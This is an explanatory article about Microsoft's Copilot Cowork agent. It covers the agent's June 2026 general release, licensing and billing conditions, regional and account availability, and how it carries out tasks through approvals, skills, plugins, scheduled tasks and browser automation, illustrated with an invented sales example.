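# Microsoft Copilot Cowork and its general release in June 2026

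## What is Copilot Cowork, and what did Microsoft release in June 2026?

Copilot Cowork (Cowork for short) is Microsoft's AI agent for office work. A user describes an outcome, such as a briefing and an agenda for Thursday's customer meeting, and Cowork looks up the relevant emails and files, writes the documents and sets up a preparation meeting with the team. On 16 June 2026 Microsoft declared Cowork generally available worldwide, its term for a finished release that eligible customers can buy and use with normal support. Cowork had previously spent about eleven weeks in a wide early-access scheme and a few more weeks with a small group of testers.

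Copilot Cowork builds on several products with similar names. Microsoft 365 is Microsoft's subscription package of office software, which includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook for mail and calendars, Teams for chat and meetings, and OneDrive and SharePoint for storage. Each subscribing organisation has its own tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that holds its users, files and settings. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid AI add-on to the package, licensed per user (Microsoft's newer help pages call it Microsoft Copilot). Cowork is a part of Copilot that people at work can use only if they have the add-on, and their organisation also pays for each task. Claude Cowork is a separate product from the AI company Anthropic, whose technology Microsoft built into its own Cowork agent.

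In the AI industry, an agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through software tools, while a chatbot only answers. Microsoft sells both in the same app, which causes much of the confusion about Cowork.

### Cowork and Copilot Chat

The chatbot is Copilot Chat. According to Microsoft's support site, anyone with an eligible Microsoft 365 business licence gets it, and an administrator decides who also gets the paid add-on. Microsoft's help page *Copilot Cowork common questions* compares the two tools. The table below condenses that comparison and adds a sample request for each tool from Microsoft's site for new users.

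| | Copilot Chat | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Size of task | A single step in a single session | A workflow of several steps across tasks and sources |
| Typical uses | A daily catch-up, project status, questions, drafts | Cleaning up an inbox or calendar, launching a project, preparing a meeting |
| What the user gets | Output to act on | Actions across apps, files and data |
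| Sample request | "Summarize this email thread and list open questions." | "Prep me for Thursday's customer review", with instructions to gather recent emails and files, write a briefing and an agenda, and arrange a preparation meeting with the team |

In practice, Chat and Cowork differ mostly in who does the last step. Someone who asks Chat about an overfull week gets a summary or some advice, then opens the calendar and moves the meetings. *Copilot Cowork*, the March post in which Microsoft introduced the agent, uses the same problem as its first example. Cowork goes through the Outlook schedule, asks what the user wants to put first, flags conflicts and low-value meetings, and proposes changes. Once the user approves, it declines or reschedules the meetings itself and blocks out time for undisturbed work.

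The distinction between Chat and Cowork is less clear than a table makes it look. Cowork also handles jobs that produce documents without changing anyone's calendar. In another of the March examples, it researches a company and produces a memo, a summary formatted for email and an Excel workbook. Chat can draft documents too. Such a job suits Cowork better when it involves many sources and many connected files, but a user may not know how many of either before starting.

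### March to June

Microsoft announced Cowork on 9 March 2026, according to the website Claw Times, as part of a batch of updates called Wave 3 of Microsoft 365 Copilot. At first, only a limited set of customers could try it, in what Microsoft called a research preview. The announcement said Cowork "helps Copilot take action, not just chat". Besides the calendar and the company research, Microsoft described Cowork preparing for a customer meeting, with a briefing document, a slide deck and scheduled preparation time. It also described Cowork planning a product launch, with a comparison of competitors, a pitch deck, and a list of milestones and their owners.

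On 30 March Microsoft opened Cowork to its Frontier program, which lets customers try features before general availability. It announced this in a second post with the same main title, *Copilot Cowork*. Features in Frontier go through early exploration and then broader testing before they are "fully released and supported", according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now offers model choice and browser use (Frontier)*. In a training module from the preview period, Microsoft warned learners that Cowork's capabilities and behaviour might change, and told them to check its output before relying on it.

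Microsoft made two larger additions in May, both for Frontier users. It brought Cowork to the Copilot app for iPhones and Android phones, so that a user could start a task on one device and pick it up on another. It also introduced plugins. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), a Microsoft employee's running log of Cowork releases, describes a plugin as a package of skills, connectors or both. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work. A connector lets Cowork read another system's data and sometimes write to it.

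Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June, although not every customer saw it that day. Microsoft scheduled the rollout from mid-June to late June, according to a notice to administrators reposted by the website PUPUWEB. *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026) overstates the availability in its headline, because only organisations that had bought the add-on, accepted usage-based billing and switched Cowork on could use it.

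### The release of 16 June

When Cowork became generally available on 16 June, customers no longer had to join the Frontier early-access scheme, and Microsoft began to charge for use. Cowork could already do most of the same things in Frontier. Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, also listed additions, only some of which were finished.

The most visible change was a toggle in the Copilot app that takes users from Chat to Cowork. Cowork's new home page, according to ilyagrebnov, let users search their past tasks, change scheduled ones and add skills and plugins.

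Nine plugins from other companies were ready: Enosix, Harvey, LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group), Miro, monday.com, Moody's, Morningstar, S&P Global Energy and TeamsMaestro. Four of the nine come from suppliers of financial or commodity-market data, which suggests the kind of customers Microsoft had in mind. Microsoft promised eight more, including ones from Adobe, Atlassian, Box and Canva. Its own data platform, Fabric, and its Dynamics 365 programs for sales, customer service and resource planning were also ready. An account manager could use these to ask for a review of the quarter's open deals without first exporting them from the sales database.

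A good part of the announcement covered cost controls, because the price of a task varies with the work it involves. Cowork is off until an administrator turns it on. Administrators can then set spending limits for the whole tenant, a group or a single user, and choose who is alerted when spending passes a threshold. A user who runs out of credits, the unit of billing, can request more from inside Cowork. Users could not see the price of each task at release, but Microsoft said they would be able to "soon after GA" (general availability).

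The compliance features connect Cowork to the tools an organisation already uses to supervise Microsoft 365. Requests, answers and finished files now came under the audit log, eDiscovery (the search of records for legal cases) and the programs that watch for risky behaviour by insiders and for improper messages. Sensitivity labels, which classify a file as confidential, carried over to what Cowork made from it. Retention rules were to follow on 22 June. Data Loss Prevention, which stops sensitive information from going where it should not, was listed only as "coming soon". Microsoft was inconsistent about insider-risk monitoring, because the release log lists it both as working and as still to come, while the announcement lists it as ready.

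Browser use stayed in Frontier. It lets Cowork operate websites through Microsoft's Edge browser on the user's own computer, so it can reach systems that have no plugin. In the release log's example, Cowork finds the details of an expense claim in the user's email, then fills in and submits the claim. The computer must stay on until the task is done, which Cowork's other work doesn't require. A choice of models from more than one company was also still in early access, and Microsoft's own cheaper model for Cowork was due in the "coming weeks".

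The general release in June 2026 covered the core of Copilot Cowork: the agent itself, its work in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, the first plugins and most of the supervision features. Several other listed features were not finished.

### Microsoft's case for the product

Microsoft's main claim in June was that the user defines the work and Cowork "returns a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation". The first announcement, in March, had several sentences on the user's control. Users could confirm progress, change course or pause at checkpoints, and they approved changes before any took effect. The June text leaves out the checkpoints and focuses on delegating work from start to finish.

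Cowork still has checkpoints. Microsoft says on its help page that Cowork asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and a task can stop with a status showing that it needs the user's input. "Completed" is best read as meaning that Cowork produces a file in its final format or puts a meeting in the calendar, where Chat would have offered text to copy. It isn't a promise that nobody needs to check the file.

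Microsoft went on to describe Cowork as "designed to be more accurate, more secure, and lower cost than other offerings". It gave five reasons, which are a seller's claims about its own product:

1. Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud. Files do not sit on the user's device, security is strong, and a task continues when the laptop is off.
2. Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding the emails, files, meetings and messages relevant to a task, gives every task the real context of the business.
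3. Cowork stays inside the organisation's existing Microsoft 365 security boundary and follows the policies already in force there.
4. Customers can run whichever AI model a task needs, and Cowork becomes more capable as Microsoft adds models.
5. Cowork costs less, because it finds information and tools efficiently, matches the model to the task and charges only for use.

The intended rival is fairly clearly Claude Cowork, the only competitor Microsoft names, in a cost comparison run by its own staff. Claw Times calls cloud operation the critical difference between the two products, since Claude Cowork runs on the user's own device. Cost is the only one of the five points in the announcement for which Microsoft gives a measurement. For "more accurate", it argues only that better context leads to better work.

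### After June

Microsoft kept adding to Cowork after the June release, so descriptions from June are partly out of date. By 24 August, the release log listed general availability for browser use, tasks that start when a particular email or Teams message arrives, a setting for how much effort Cowork puts into a task, and newer OpenAI models.

Microsoft unveiled a redesigned Copilot app on 25 September, separate from the redesign that had added the toggle. The app has three parts (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*): Home, which combines Chat and Cowork; Code, which builds small apps from plain-language descriptions; and Autopilot, an agent that keeps working while its user is away. The press called it a "super app". Most of it was not yet on general release (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*), and Microsoft had set no timeline.

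Home became generally available on 17 November, at Microsoft's Ignite conference. It has a single box for requests and a shared history of chats and tasks, according to Microsoft's *Home* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) found that only 76 of the 215 features Microsoft presented at the conference were generally available, most of them for its cloud platform Azure, and counted Home as one of the two real releases for Microsoft 365 users.

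Home also changes how people come to use Cowork. In September Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, had promised that users would soon not have to choose a mode, because Copilot would route each request to Chat, Cowork or Code (reprinted in Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*). In the version Microsoft released in November, the app may instead recommend Cowork when a request in Chat looks complex, and it moves the task only "if you agree" (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). That choice also affects the budget, because the add-on's fixed fee includes Chat, while Cowork is metered. Some users will still see the older arrangement for a while. Microsoft says on its support site that Home "is still rolling out", and its instructions for new users still begin with the toggle.

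## Who can use it?

At work, people can use Copilot Cowork if their employer has given them a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, an administrator has switched Cowork on and chosen how to pay for it, and a spending policy covers them. Some private subscribers have also had access to a preview since August 2026 or earlier.

The June release widened access to Cowork, though to far fewer people than the "everyone" in Moore's headline. During the preview, an organisation had to enrol in the Frontier program, and Cowork worked only in English, according to *MC1265767*, Microsoft's notice to administrators at the time. The June release removed the enrolment requirement and added more languages.

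### The conditions at work

Users first need a Copilot licence, but the licence includes no Cowork use, as Microsoft told administrators in its notice about the general release, *MC1393471* (2026). A firm can therefore pay for Copilot for its whole staff and still have nobody who can use Cowork.

Small firms can buy a different version of the add-on, Microsoft 365 Copilot Business. That version also qualifies, according to Pax8's *Copilot Cowork Is Here*, a guide for Microsoft resellers. A small firm that buys through Pax8 needs a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, because Cowork charges go on the Azure bill. Someone with the firm's Global Administrator role must then connect that subscription to Cowork.

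Until recently, customers also needed a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription to buy either version of the add-on. Microsoft now sells both versions without one, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026), published on 2 December. This could bring Cowork some new customers, but it is unclear how much the agent could do for a firm that keeps its mail and files outside Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, where Cowork does most of its work.

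Once a firm has licences, an administrator has to turn on Cowork by setting up billing. According to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, the administrator does this on the Cost Management page of the Microsoft 365 admin center. They choose the Azure subscription to be charged, decide whether to limit monthly spending, name the people who should get alerts, and select "Activate". This switches on a default spending policy, which sets who may spend credits on which services.

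The default policy covers every user in the organisation, so an administrator who accepts the suggested settings opens Cowork to all licence holders at once. A firm that wants to start with one department, such as finance, has to select that group during setup. Administrators can't add people to a policy individually. They have to put them in a security group and then add the group.

Only a Global Administrator or a Billing Administrator can choose the billing method. An AI Administrator can write spending policies but can't make this choice. The person running a company's AI project may therefore have licences for a whole department but still have to wait for a colleague to connect the Azure account.

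Licensed employees can't use Cowork unless a policy covers them. They can request access, and the administrator then sees "Not in a policy" beside their name and can add them to one. Employees who reach a monthly spending limit lose access until the first of the next month.

Employees may see Cowork in the app without being able to use it. Microsoft gives administrators a discovery setting for services that charge by use. If the setting is on but billing isn't set up, employees can see Cowork and request it, but an administrator has to review and approve the request. If the setting is off, only people for whom the firm has already set up billing can see Cowork.

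### What happened to the preview users

The billing requirement affected many organisations that had been using Cowork for free. Microsoft said in June that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, was using it after the preview. Microsoft didn't say how many employees at those companies were using it.

A tenant could use Cowork without charge until 1 July if at least one of its users had used it in Frontier between 30 March and 16 June. Microsoft began billing all other tenants on 16 June.

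Microsoft told administrators in *MC1393468 Cowork in Frontier* (2026) that existing users could keep using Cowork until 30 June even if their organisation had not set up billing. From 23 June, a message in the app showed them when their access would expire. Administrators could also add more Frontier users during those two weeks at no cost.

On 1 July, users whose organisations had set up billing kept their access to Cowork, and the rest lost it. Microsoft kept the past chats of those who lost access and the files Cowork had made for them, so that they could return to them if their organisation set up billing later. Frontier members now had to pay for Cowork like other customers.

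### Countries, governments and schools

Microsoft called the June release worldwide, but it made Cowork available only in countries that Anthropic supports. Anthropic limits where customers may use its models, even when another company supplies them. Microsoft has exceptions for a few of its worldwide products, but it stated on its help page that Cowork was not one of them.

In June the restriction made sense because the finished version of Cowork ran on Anthropic's models, and only Frontier users could choose OpenAI's GPT 5.5. That explanation has since become weaker. Newer OpenAI models reached general availability in Cowork by August, and Microsoft added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, according to *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). By the end of that month, Microsoft was telling administrators to check that they had enabled Anthropic's models "if your organization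 plans to use them with Cowork", which implies that an organisation can use Cowork without them.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has also lifted the regional limit, as it does not appear to have announced an end to it. The help page that set out the limit already listed GPT 5.5 among Cowork's models, so Microsoft was restricting the whole product and not only the part that relied on Anthropic. Adding more OpenAI models would therefore not end the restriction by itself. A firm with staff in a country that Anthropic doesn't support would be wise to check before planning to use Cowork there.

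Microsoft offers Anthropic's models and related features to customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland, only if they have enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor in their settings. A subprocessor is a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. In June, a European firm that did not enable Anthropic would have had no model for Cowork to run on, unless it joined Frontier to use GPT 5.5. It should now be able to use OpenAI's models instead.

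American government bodies often use separate versions of Microsoft's cloud, and the June release does not seem to have included these. Both entries in the *MC1393471* schedule were marked "Worldwide", whereas Microsoft usually lists its government clouds by name. Microsoft has since announced Anthropic models for Copilot Chat in one of them, the Government Community Cloud. That removes one possible obstacle to releasing Cowork there, but it is uncertain whether Microsoft has done so.

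Cowork is generally available for "work or school accounts", according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), and Microsoft sets the same conditions for both types of account. A lecturer with an ordinary university account can't use Cowork unless the university buys the Copilot licence and agrees to pay for the tasks.

### Personal accounts

The general release in June was for organisations. A preview for personal accounts was running by August 2026, the date on Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), but its exact start date is unclear. On 18 August, Microsoft began moving users of its consumer Copilot app to an updated app that accepts both personal and work accounts. The updated app keeps the two kinds of account separate and does not share data between them.

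Cowork for personal accounts was still a preview in late November, and Microsoft warned that it might change the product substantially before release. Users must sign in with a personal account that has "an eligible Microsoft 365 subscription". Microsoft doesn't define "eligible" in its instructions, but the Personal, Family, Premium and Pro plans probably all qualify, because Microsoft is moving their subscribers' content from Copilot Tasks, an earlier tool for personal accounts, into Cowork. Free accounts probably don't qualify, since Microsoft tells their holders to buy a subscription if they want to "tackle complex multi-step tasks".

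Pro is the newest of these plans and costs $99.99 a month, about six times as much as Premium. Its main extras are more Copilot access and more storage, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026). Heavy users might want the extra access, but someone who only wants to try Cowork probably doesn't need Pro.

More people may also have gained access in October. *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits* (Giret, 2026) reported that Microsoft was then extending AI features to all members of a Family or Premium plan. If those features include the Cowork preview, a subscriber's partner or children might get it too.

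The personal version does much of what the work version does with documents, email and calendars. It can't post in Teams, search an organisation for files and people, or work with files in SharePoint. Most private users would have little use for those functions.

Microsoft offers custom skills, which users write for their own recurring jobs, only for work and school accounts. People with personal accounts may miss them. Someone who produces a monthly club newsletter, for example, has to explain the format each time or attach a document with the instructions.

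Private users don't need an administrator or a spending policy. Microsoft instead limits their usage, and says these limits may change during the preview and vary with the state of its systems.

### Three people, in June and in December

An employee with a Copilot licence can use Cowork only if their employer has set up billing and included them in a policy. The licence alone is not enough. These conditions applied at the general release in June and still apply in December, although the rollout continued until late June. Employees who had already used Cowork in Frontier could keep using it until 30 June, even if their employer had done neither.

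Her brother works for a firm that has no Copilot licences, so he couldn't use Cowork at work in June and he can't in December, even if his firm gives him Copilot Chat. To have Cowork prepare a meeting from his firm's emails and files, he needs his employer to buy the licence and turn Cowork on. If he paid for a personal plan himself, he could probably have Cowork sort out his private inbox. Microsoft also lets people use Copilot from a personal subscription on work files in programs such as Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, unless their employer blocks it, but it does not name Cowork as part of that arrangement.

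The June 2026 release did not give access to people who have a Microsoft 365 Personal subscription and no employer. In December they can probably use the preview, because Microsoft is moving Personal subscribers' old Copilot Tasks into Cowork. If Cowork is available in their country, they can ask it to plan a trip and put the dates in their calendar without needing anyone's permission.

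## How does it carry out a task?

Copilot Cowork splits a request into steps and shows its progress as it works through them. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, a description of the agent's design and limits, Cowork plans the steps, loads the skills it needs, carries out each step, asks for approval where necessary, and returns the results for the user to check.

In this fictional example, Ines sells warehouse software. On Thursday she meets the purchasing manager of Halden Foods, a customer whose contract is up for renewal. The facts she needs are in a long email thread and an Excel workbook of usage figures on OneDrive. She wants a slide deck for the meeting, emailed to her colleagues Tomas and Ruth beforehand.

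Chris Menard Training's *How to Use Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork to Build Word Docs* shows a trainer giving Cowork a similar job. The trainer asks it to find all the emails about a conference, summarise them in Word, build a short deck for executives, and send everything to a colleague with a Teams meeting attached.

### From request to plan

Ines types into Cowork: "Prepare me for Thursday's renewal meeting with Halden Foods. Use my emails with their purchasing manager and the attached workbook. Make a deck of up to eight slides on usage, open complaints and price options, and email it to Tomas and Ruth with a short summary." She attaches the workbook from OneDrive.

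She could also have dictated the request or started in Copilot Chat. Microsoft says that when a user moves a job from Chat to Cowork, Copilot carries over the request and the relevant parts of the chat.

The detail in her request helps, because Cowork works best when the user names the recipients, the format and the expected outcome. It may misread a vague request. For example, "Sort out the Halden renewal" might produce a deck or a draft reply to the customer.

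Cowork breaks the request into smaller jobs without Ines having to think of them: find the emails, read the workbook, compare this year's usage with last year's, build the slides, write the email, ask permission, and send it. It normally does these in order, although early-access users can now have several AI models work on different parts at once. The approval prompts cover individual actions, not the whole plan, so someone who wants to see the plan first can ask for it in the request.

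### Finding the right emails and files

Ines attached the workbook, but she only described the emails. Cowork uses Work IQ to find them.

An ordinary search matches words, so it would miss an email about "next year's terms" if Ines searched for "renewal". Work IQ "continuously builds a semantic understanding" of the organisation's data, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*, meaning it relates items by what they are about. Microsoft says it also learns how people work, including which projects matter to them, whom they work with and for, and how often they collaborate. That could help Cowork work out who "their purchasing manager" is, even though Ines never gave a name.

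Cowork can find only what Ines could open, because Work IQ applies her permissions. If the finance department keeps the current price list in a folder that is closed to her, Cowork may find only an older list in her mailbox. Microsoft warns that Cowork may produce inaccurate information when an organisation's data is incomplete or out of date. If a user knows which file is right, it is safer to attach it, as Ines did with the workbook.

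Cowork keeps track of the task within a conversation, but the Application card says that its memory "does not persist across conversations". Ines would have to explain her preferences again at the next renewal. Microsoft has since reduced this problem with Projects, which became generally available in November. A project keeps related chats, tasks and files together, and the user adds instructions and sources to it once. Copilot then searches that material first, followed by the rest of the user's Microsoft 365 data.

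### Working in the cloud

An AI model by itself only produces output such as text. To search a mailbox or create a file, it has to call a tool, which is a piece of software that does the job and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose the next step. In Ines's case, Cowork might call one tool to search her mail and another to open the workbook, then run a short script to calculate how usage has changed.

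Ines wouldn't necessarily see the script. Microsoft runs some background operations without showing the individual steps, to keep the conversation focused on results, so the log on her screen is a good but incomplete record of what Cowork is doing. If she wants to know how it got a percentage on slide three, she can ask it or check the figure in the workbook.

All of this happens on Microsoft's servers, in what ilyagrebnov calls a "protected, sandboxed cloud environment". A sandbox is a closed-off computing space where programs can reach the outside only through openings its operator provides. For Cowork, these are mainly its tools for mail, files, calendars and other services. If a script goes wrong there, it shouldn't damage anything on Ines's laptop.

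Cowork can still do harm from inside the sandbox. If it sends Tomas and Ruth the wrong email, they will receive it. The approval step protects against that kind of mistake.

Because Cowork runs in the cloud, it can also continue working when the laptop is off. The Copilot app on Ines's computer only displays the task and passes on her instructions, so she can close the lid and check progress on her phone. Microsoft says that if her connection drops, Cowork keeps working and saves what it does in the meantime.

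If Cowork asks a question after Ines leaves, the task waits with the status "Needs user input" until she answers. A user who plans to leave a long task running can make this less likely by staying for the first few minutes and including likely decisions, such as which prices to use, in the request.

### What the user sees

Cowork posts short updates in the conversation as it works. A panel on the right shows a progress bar, the input and output files, and the skills in use. The table shows Ines's task as it moves through these screens.

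| Stage | What Cowork does | What Ines sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Receives her text and the workbook | Her message, with the attached file |
| Planning | Divides the job into steps | An animation while Cowork processes the message |
| Skills | Loads instructions for Excel, PowerPoint and email | A notice such as "Preparing to compose emails", and the names of the skills in the side panel |
| Research | Finds the emails and reads the workbook | Updates such as "Searching OneDrive" |
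| Question | Finds two price sheets and asks which to use | A set of answers, with room to type her own |
| Deck | Creates the PowerPoint file | The file in the output folder, with a preview beside the conversation |
| Approval | Prepares the email but doesn't send it | The draft with its recipients, and a Send button |
| End | Sends the email | The status "Done" |

Ines could skip the question about prices. Cowork would then continue with the information it had, which is fine for the colour of a chart but risky for a price that a customer will see.

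Cowork saves the finished deck to her OneDrive, where she can edit it like any other file. She can open it beside the conversation or in PowerPoint. Since June Cowork has been able to build decks on a company's official templates. In November Microsoft began adding Brand Kit, which lets a user name the company's brand kit in the request and have Cowork apply its colours, fonts and writing style. The deck can still contain errors, such as a wrong number, and Microsoft tells users to treat what Cowork writes as a draft.

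### Changing course and stopping

Halfway through, Ines remembers that Halden has already ruled out a three-year contract. She can send "Leave out the three-year option" without stopping the task. The message joins a queue above the input box, and Cowork adjusts its approach when it reaches the message. It may finish a slide about the three-year contract first and then have to change it.

Ines can pause Cowork in two ways. A soft pause lets it finish the current step, so she can check the slides before it writes the email. A hard pause stops it immediately, even in the middle of a step, which is useful if she sees it working from the wrong customer's workbook. "Resume" continues the task from where it stopped.

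Cowork has two "Cancel" buttons. Clicking the one among the conversation controls ends the current work, and Ines can then give a new instruction. Clicking the one on an approval prompt refuses only that action, and Cowork carries on with the rest of the request. If Ines cancels the email to Tomas and Ruth from its approval prompt, she still has her deck.

Microsoft describes cancelling only as stopping work, so Ines can't expect it to bring back an email that Cowork has already sent. She should therefore read the approval prompt carefully, especially to check that Cowork has found the right Ruth. The prompt also lets her allow similar actions for the rest of the conversation, which saves time but means she can't check each one first.

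### Skills

Cowork loads skills as a task calls for them. Ines's deck needs the PowerPoint skill, and the email needs another.

The latest edition of Microsoft's main help page for Cowork, from September, lists fourteen built-in skills. Four handle Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Email, Scheduling, Calendar Management, Meetings and Daily Briefing help manage the working day. Enterprise Search searches the organisation's own material, and Deep Research compiles a longer analysis from many sources. Communications drafts messages such as status updates and announcements. Adaptive Cards presents an answer as a card with buttons or data, and App builds small applications.

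These skills cover general office work, but they can't tell Cowork how Ines's company prepares a renewal. She can write a custom skill for that. It is a text file called SKILL.md, which has a name and a description at the top and ordinary written instructions underneath. Hers might look like this (the example is invented):

```
---
name: Renewal Brief
description: Use when I ask for material for a customer renewal meeting.
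---
Read my latest emails with the customer and their usage workbook.
Make a deck of no more than eight slides: usage, open complaints,
price options, next steps.
Take prices only from the sheet called "Approved".
If a figure is missing, write "missing" on the slide. Do not estimate it.
Keep the covering email under 100 words.
```

With this skill, Cowork shouldn't need to ask which price sheet to use. Ines's request can also be shorter, because the number of slides and their subjects are already in the file.

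Microsoft's *Customize Copilot Cowork* advises users to explain in a skill's short description when Cowork should use it, since this helps Cowork choose the right skill. "Renewal stuff" would be too vague. If Ines had several skills for customer meetings, she would need to make the differences between them clear in their descriptions.

Cowork can ask her questions and draft the skill file, or she can upload a finished skill or put one in the right OneDrive folder herself. Cowork looks for custom skills at the start of each conversation, so she should test any change in a new conversation.

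Each user can have up to 50 custom skills, a limit Microsoft repeats in the September overview. In June, it also allowed up to 1 MB for each SKILL.md file and up to 20 companion files per skill, with a combined limit of 10 MB. Companion files can hold scripts or reference material, such as the discount rules at Ines's company. Fifty skills should be plenty for one person, since most people would have trouble keeping track of far fewer.

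A user can share a skill with particular colleagues and remain its owner. The owner's edits then reach everyone who has the skill, which is useful when the discount rules change, but mistakes spread just as easily. Microsoft doesn't check custom skills, and the AI model may not follow a skill's instructions perfectly, so Ines should still compare the prices in the deck with the approved sheet.

### Plugins and connectors

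Ines's emails and workbook are in Microsoft 365. If her company keeps its customer records somewhere else, such as in a sales database, Cowork needs a plugin to use them. The plugin's connector gives Cowork access to the database, and its skills contain instructions for working with the records.

Users can add the plugins that their organisation allows, and administrators can install others for them. The first time Cowork uses a connector, the user may have to sign in to the outside service, even if an administrator installed the plugin. Cowork then saves the authorisation and selects the plugin's skills automatically when a task seems to need them. Microsoft recommends turning off unused plugins to keep results focused.

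Companies can also build their own plugins. If they have already made one for Claude Cowork, they can upload it, and Microsoft's software converts it.

The selection has grown considerably since June. Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, from October, announced ready-made skills for sales, customer service, education and law. In November Microsoft expanded its Sales plugin, which now includes 19 skills for jobs such as account briefs, pitch decks and customer business reviews. Ines might find one that does most of what her own skill does. She would still need somewhere to put the company's own rules, such as which price sheet to trust.

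Copilot can also use connectors to create, update and delete data in other systems, where the connector's publisher provides the necessary tools. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced the general availability of these write actions in Chat and Cowork on 9 November, though some Cowork connectors could already write data before then. After the meeting, Ines could ask Cowork to record the new renewal date in the sales database, if its connector supports that. She could also have it delete a duplicate record, so a mistake with a connector could be more serious than a bad slide.

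### Tasks that start without a new request

Ines started her task by asking for it. Cowork can also start one on a schedule or in response to an event.

To create a scheduled task, the user describes it in ordinary language, such as "Every Monday at 8 AM, list the contracts that come up for renewal in the next 60 days." Cowork sets up the schedule, and the user can edit, pause or delete it later. Microsoft's June instructions allow up to five scheduled prompts. When users switch one on, they can run it immediately or wait for the scheduled time. Running it immediately is better the first time, because the user can watch it and deal with any approvals.

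Event-driven tasks, which Microsoft added in the summer, are useful for things that happen at unpredictable times. They start when a particular email or Teams message arrives, or in connection with a meeting. The user can specify a sender, a mention of their own name, a keyword or topic, or the name of an event. Ines could write, "When Halden's purchasing manager emails me about the renewal, update my notes and draft a reply."

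One of Microsoft's own examples in the release log is similar to hers. A customer writes about a renewal, and Cowork summarises the thread and collects the deal terms and account history. It looks for risks in usage, open support tickets and the customer's tone. It then compares the options in Excel, including offering a discount and walking away, and prepares a reply and a one-page brief. The example describes what Microsoft wants Cowork to do and doesn't show how well it has worked for a real customer.

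In October Microsoft extended event-driven tasks to other companies' systems. The makers of each plugin or connector decide which events it supports. Ines can therefore have a task start when a colleague changes a deal in the sales database only if the database's plugin or connector supports that event.

An event-driven task has the same permissions as the person who created it. Microsoft says that if the task would send a message or change a record in another system, Cowork prepares the action and waits for approval. Braintree, a firm that helps companies adopt Microsoft's software, suggests starting with one event the user already handles by hand and checking the first few runs. This is sensible because a badly chosen keyword could start the task many times a day, and each run costs money.

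Microsoft is also testing suggested tasks based on a user's email, meetings and Teams chats. Some early-access users have seen them below the text box since November. Cowork might suggest preparing for the Halden meeting before Ines thinks of it, but it starts only if she selects the suggestion.

### Using websites through Edge

Suppose Halden records its complaints on a supplier website that has no plugin. Ines can sign in and read them, but Cowork's servers have no connection to the site. Cowork can use browser automation instead.

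Cowork opens a hidden tab in Microsoft Edge on Ines's computer and works there while she stays in the conversation. Because the tab is in her browser, Cowork uses the sites she is already signed in to and has the same access she does. Microsoft says that her passwords and the data that keeps her signed in remain on her device. Cowork shows her updates as it works and asks her before submitting personal data or changing anything.

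Cowork pauses and returns control of the browser to the user when a site requires a code from their phone, a new sign-in or proof that they are human. It brings the tab to the front, explains what they need to do and continues once they have finished. If they can't complete the step, Cowork stops and reports what remains.

This part of the work happens on her computer, so Cowork pauses the browser task if she closes the tab, loses her connection or lets the laptop go to sleep. She can return to the conversation later and write "continue". Cowork can still do the parts that don't need the browser, so it might finish the slides on usage and prices and tell her that the complaints are missing.

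Browser automation is off by default, so an administrator has to allow it. The user also needs an up-to-date version of Edge and has to sign in to it with the same work account as in Cowork. According to Microsoft's instructions from June, browser automation works only when Cowork itself is open in Edge, not in the desktop or phone app. futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026), a hands-on test from late August, found the same restriction.

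One tester had Cowork build a small AI agent on another Microsoft website by filling in the forms there. Cowork succeeded, but not on every attempt. In one run it failed to find the right data source on the page. The tester then had Cowork run the new agent, turn the output into a report and email it. This second job is the more useful demonstration because it combined a website with Cowork's ordinary work on documents and mail. These results are one person's experience, and the tester still called the feature a preview, although Microsoft had announced its general availability by then.

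The author's main criticism was that browser automation doesn't work in scheduled or background tasks, so Ines can't have Cowork collect Halden's complaints every Monday before she arrives. She has to be there with Edge open. A connector, if one exists, is much better for regular work.

### Building an app

Some work is better suited to an app than to a document. If Ines's team prepares the same renewal table every week, she can ask Cowork to turn it into a small app where colleagues can look up a customer and update the status. She describes what she wants, tries the result and asks for changes, without having to write code.

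The app-building feature was in early access in September and became generally available on 17 November. Users can start from a description or from the result of an earlier task, then publish the app and share it. The app runs inside the organisation's tenant on Copilot Managed Runtime, and administrators can see and manage every app from the Microsoft 365 admin center. Administrators' access could matter in a few years, when Ines has left and her team still depends on the renewal tracker.

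### Technical limits

Microsoft's documentation lists several fixed limits. For each one, the table gives the date of the newest Microsoft help page that states it.

| Subject | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's device | Cowork can't open or edit them | June 2026 |
| Encrypted files | Cowork can't read them, even if the user can | June 2026 |
| Deleting | Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint | June 2026 |
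| Length of a request | Up to 250,000 characters | June 2026 |
| Uploads | Each file must be smaller than 200 MB | June 2026 |
| Downloading results together | Up to 50 files and 500 MB in one archive | June 2026 |
| Scheduled prompts | Five | June 2026 |
| Custom skills | 50 per user | September 2026 |

The release log, which runs to 24 August, lists no changes to the June limits. Microsoft has added a lot to Cowork since June, however, so an organisation that relies on one of these limits should check that it still applies.

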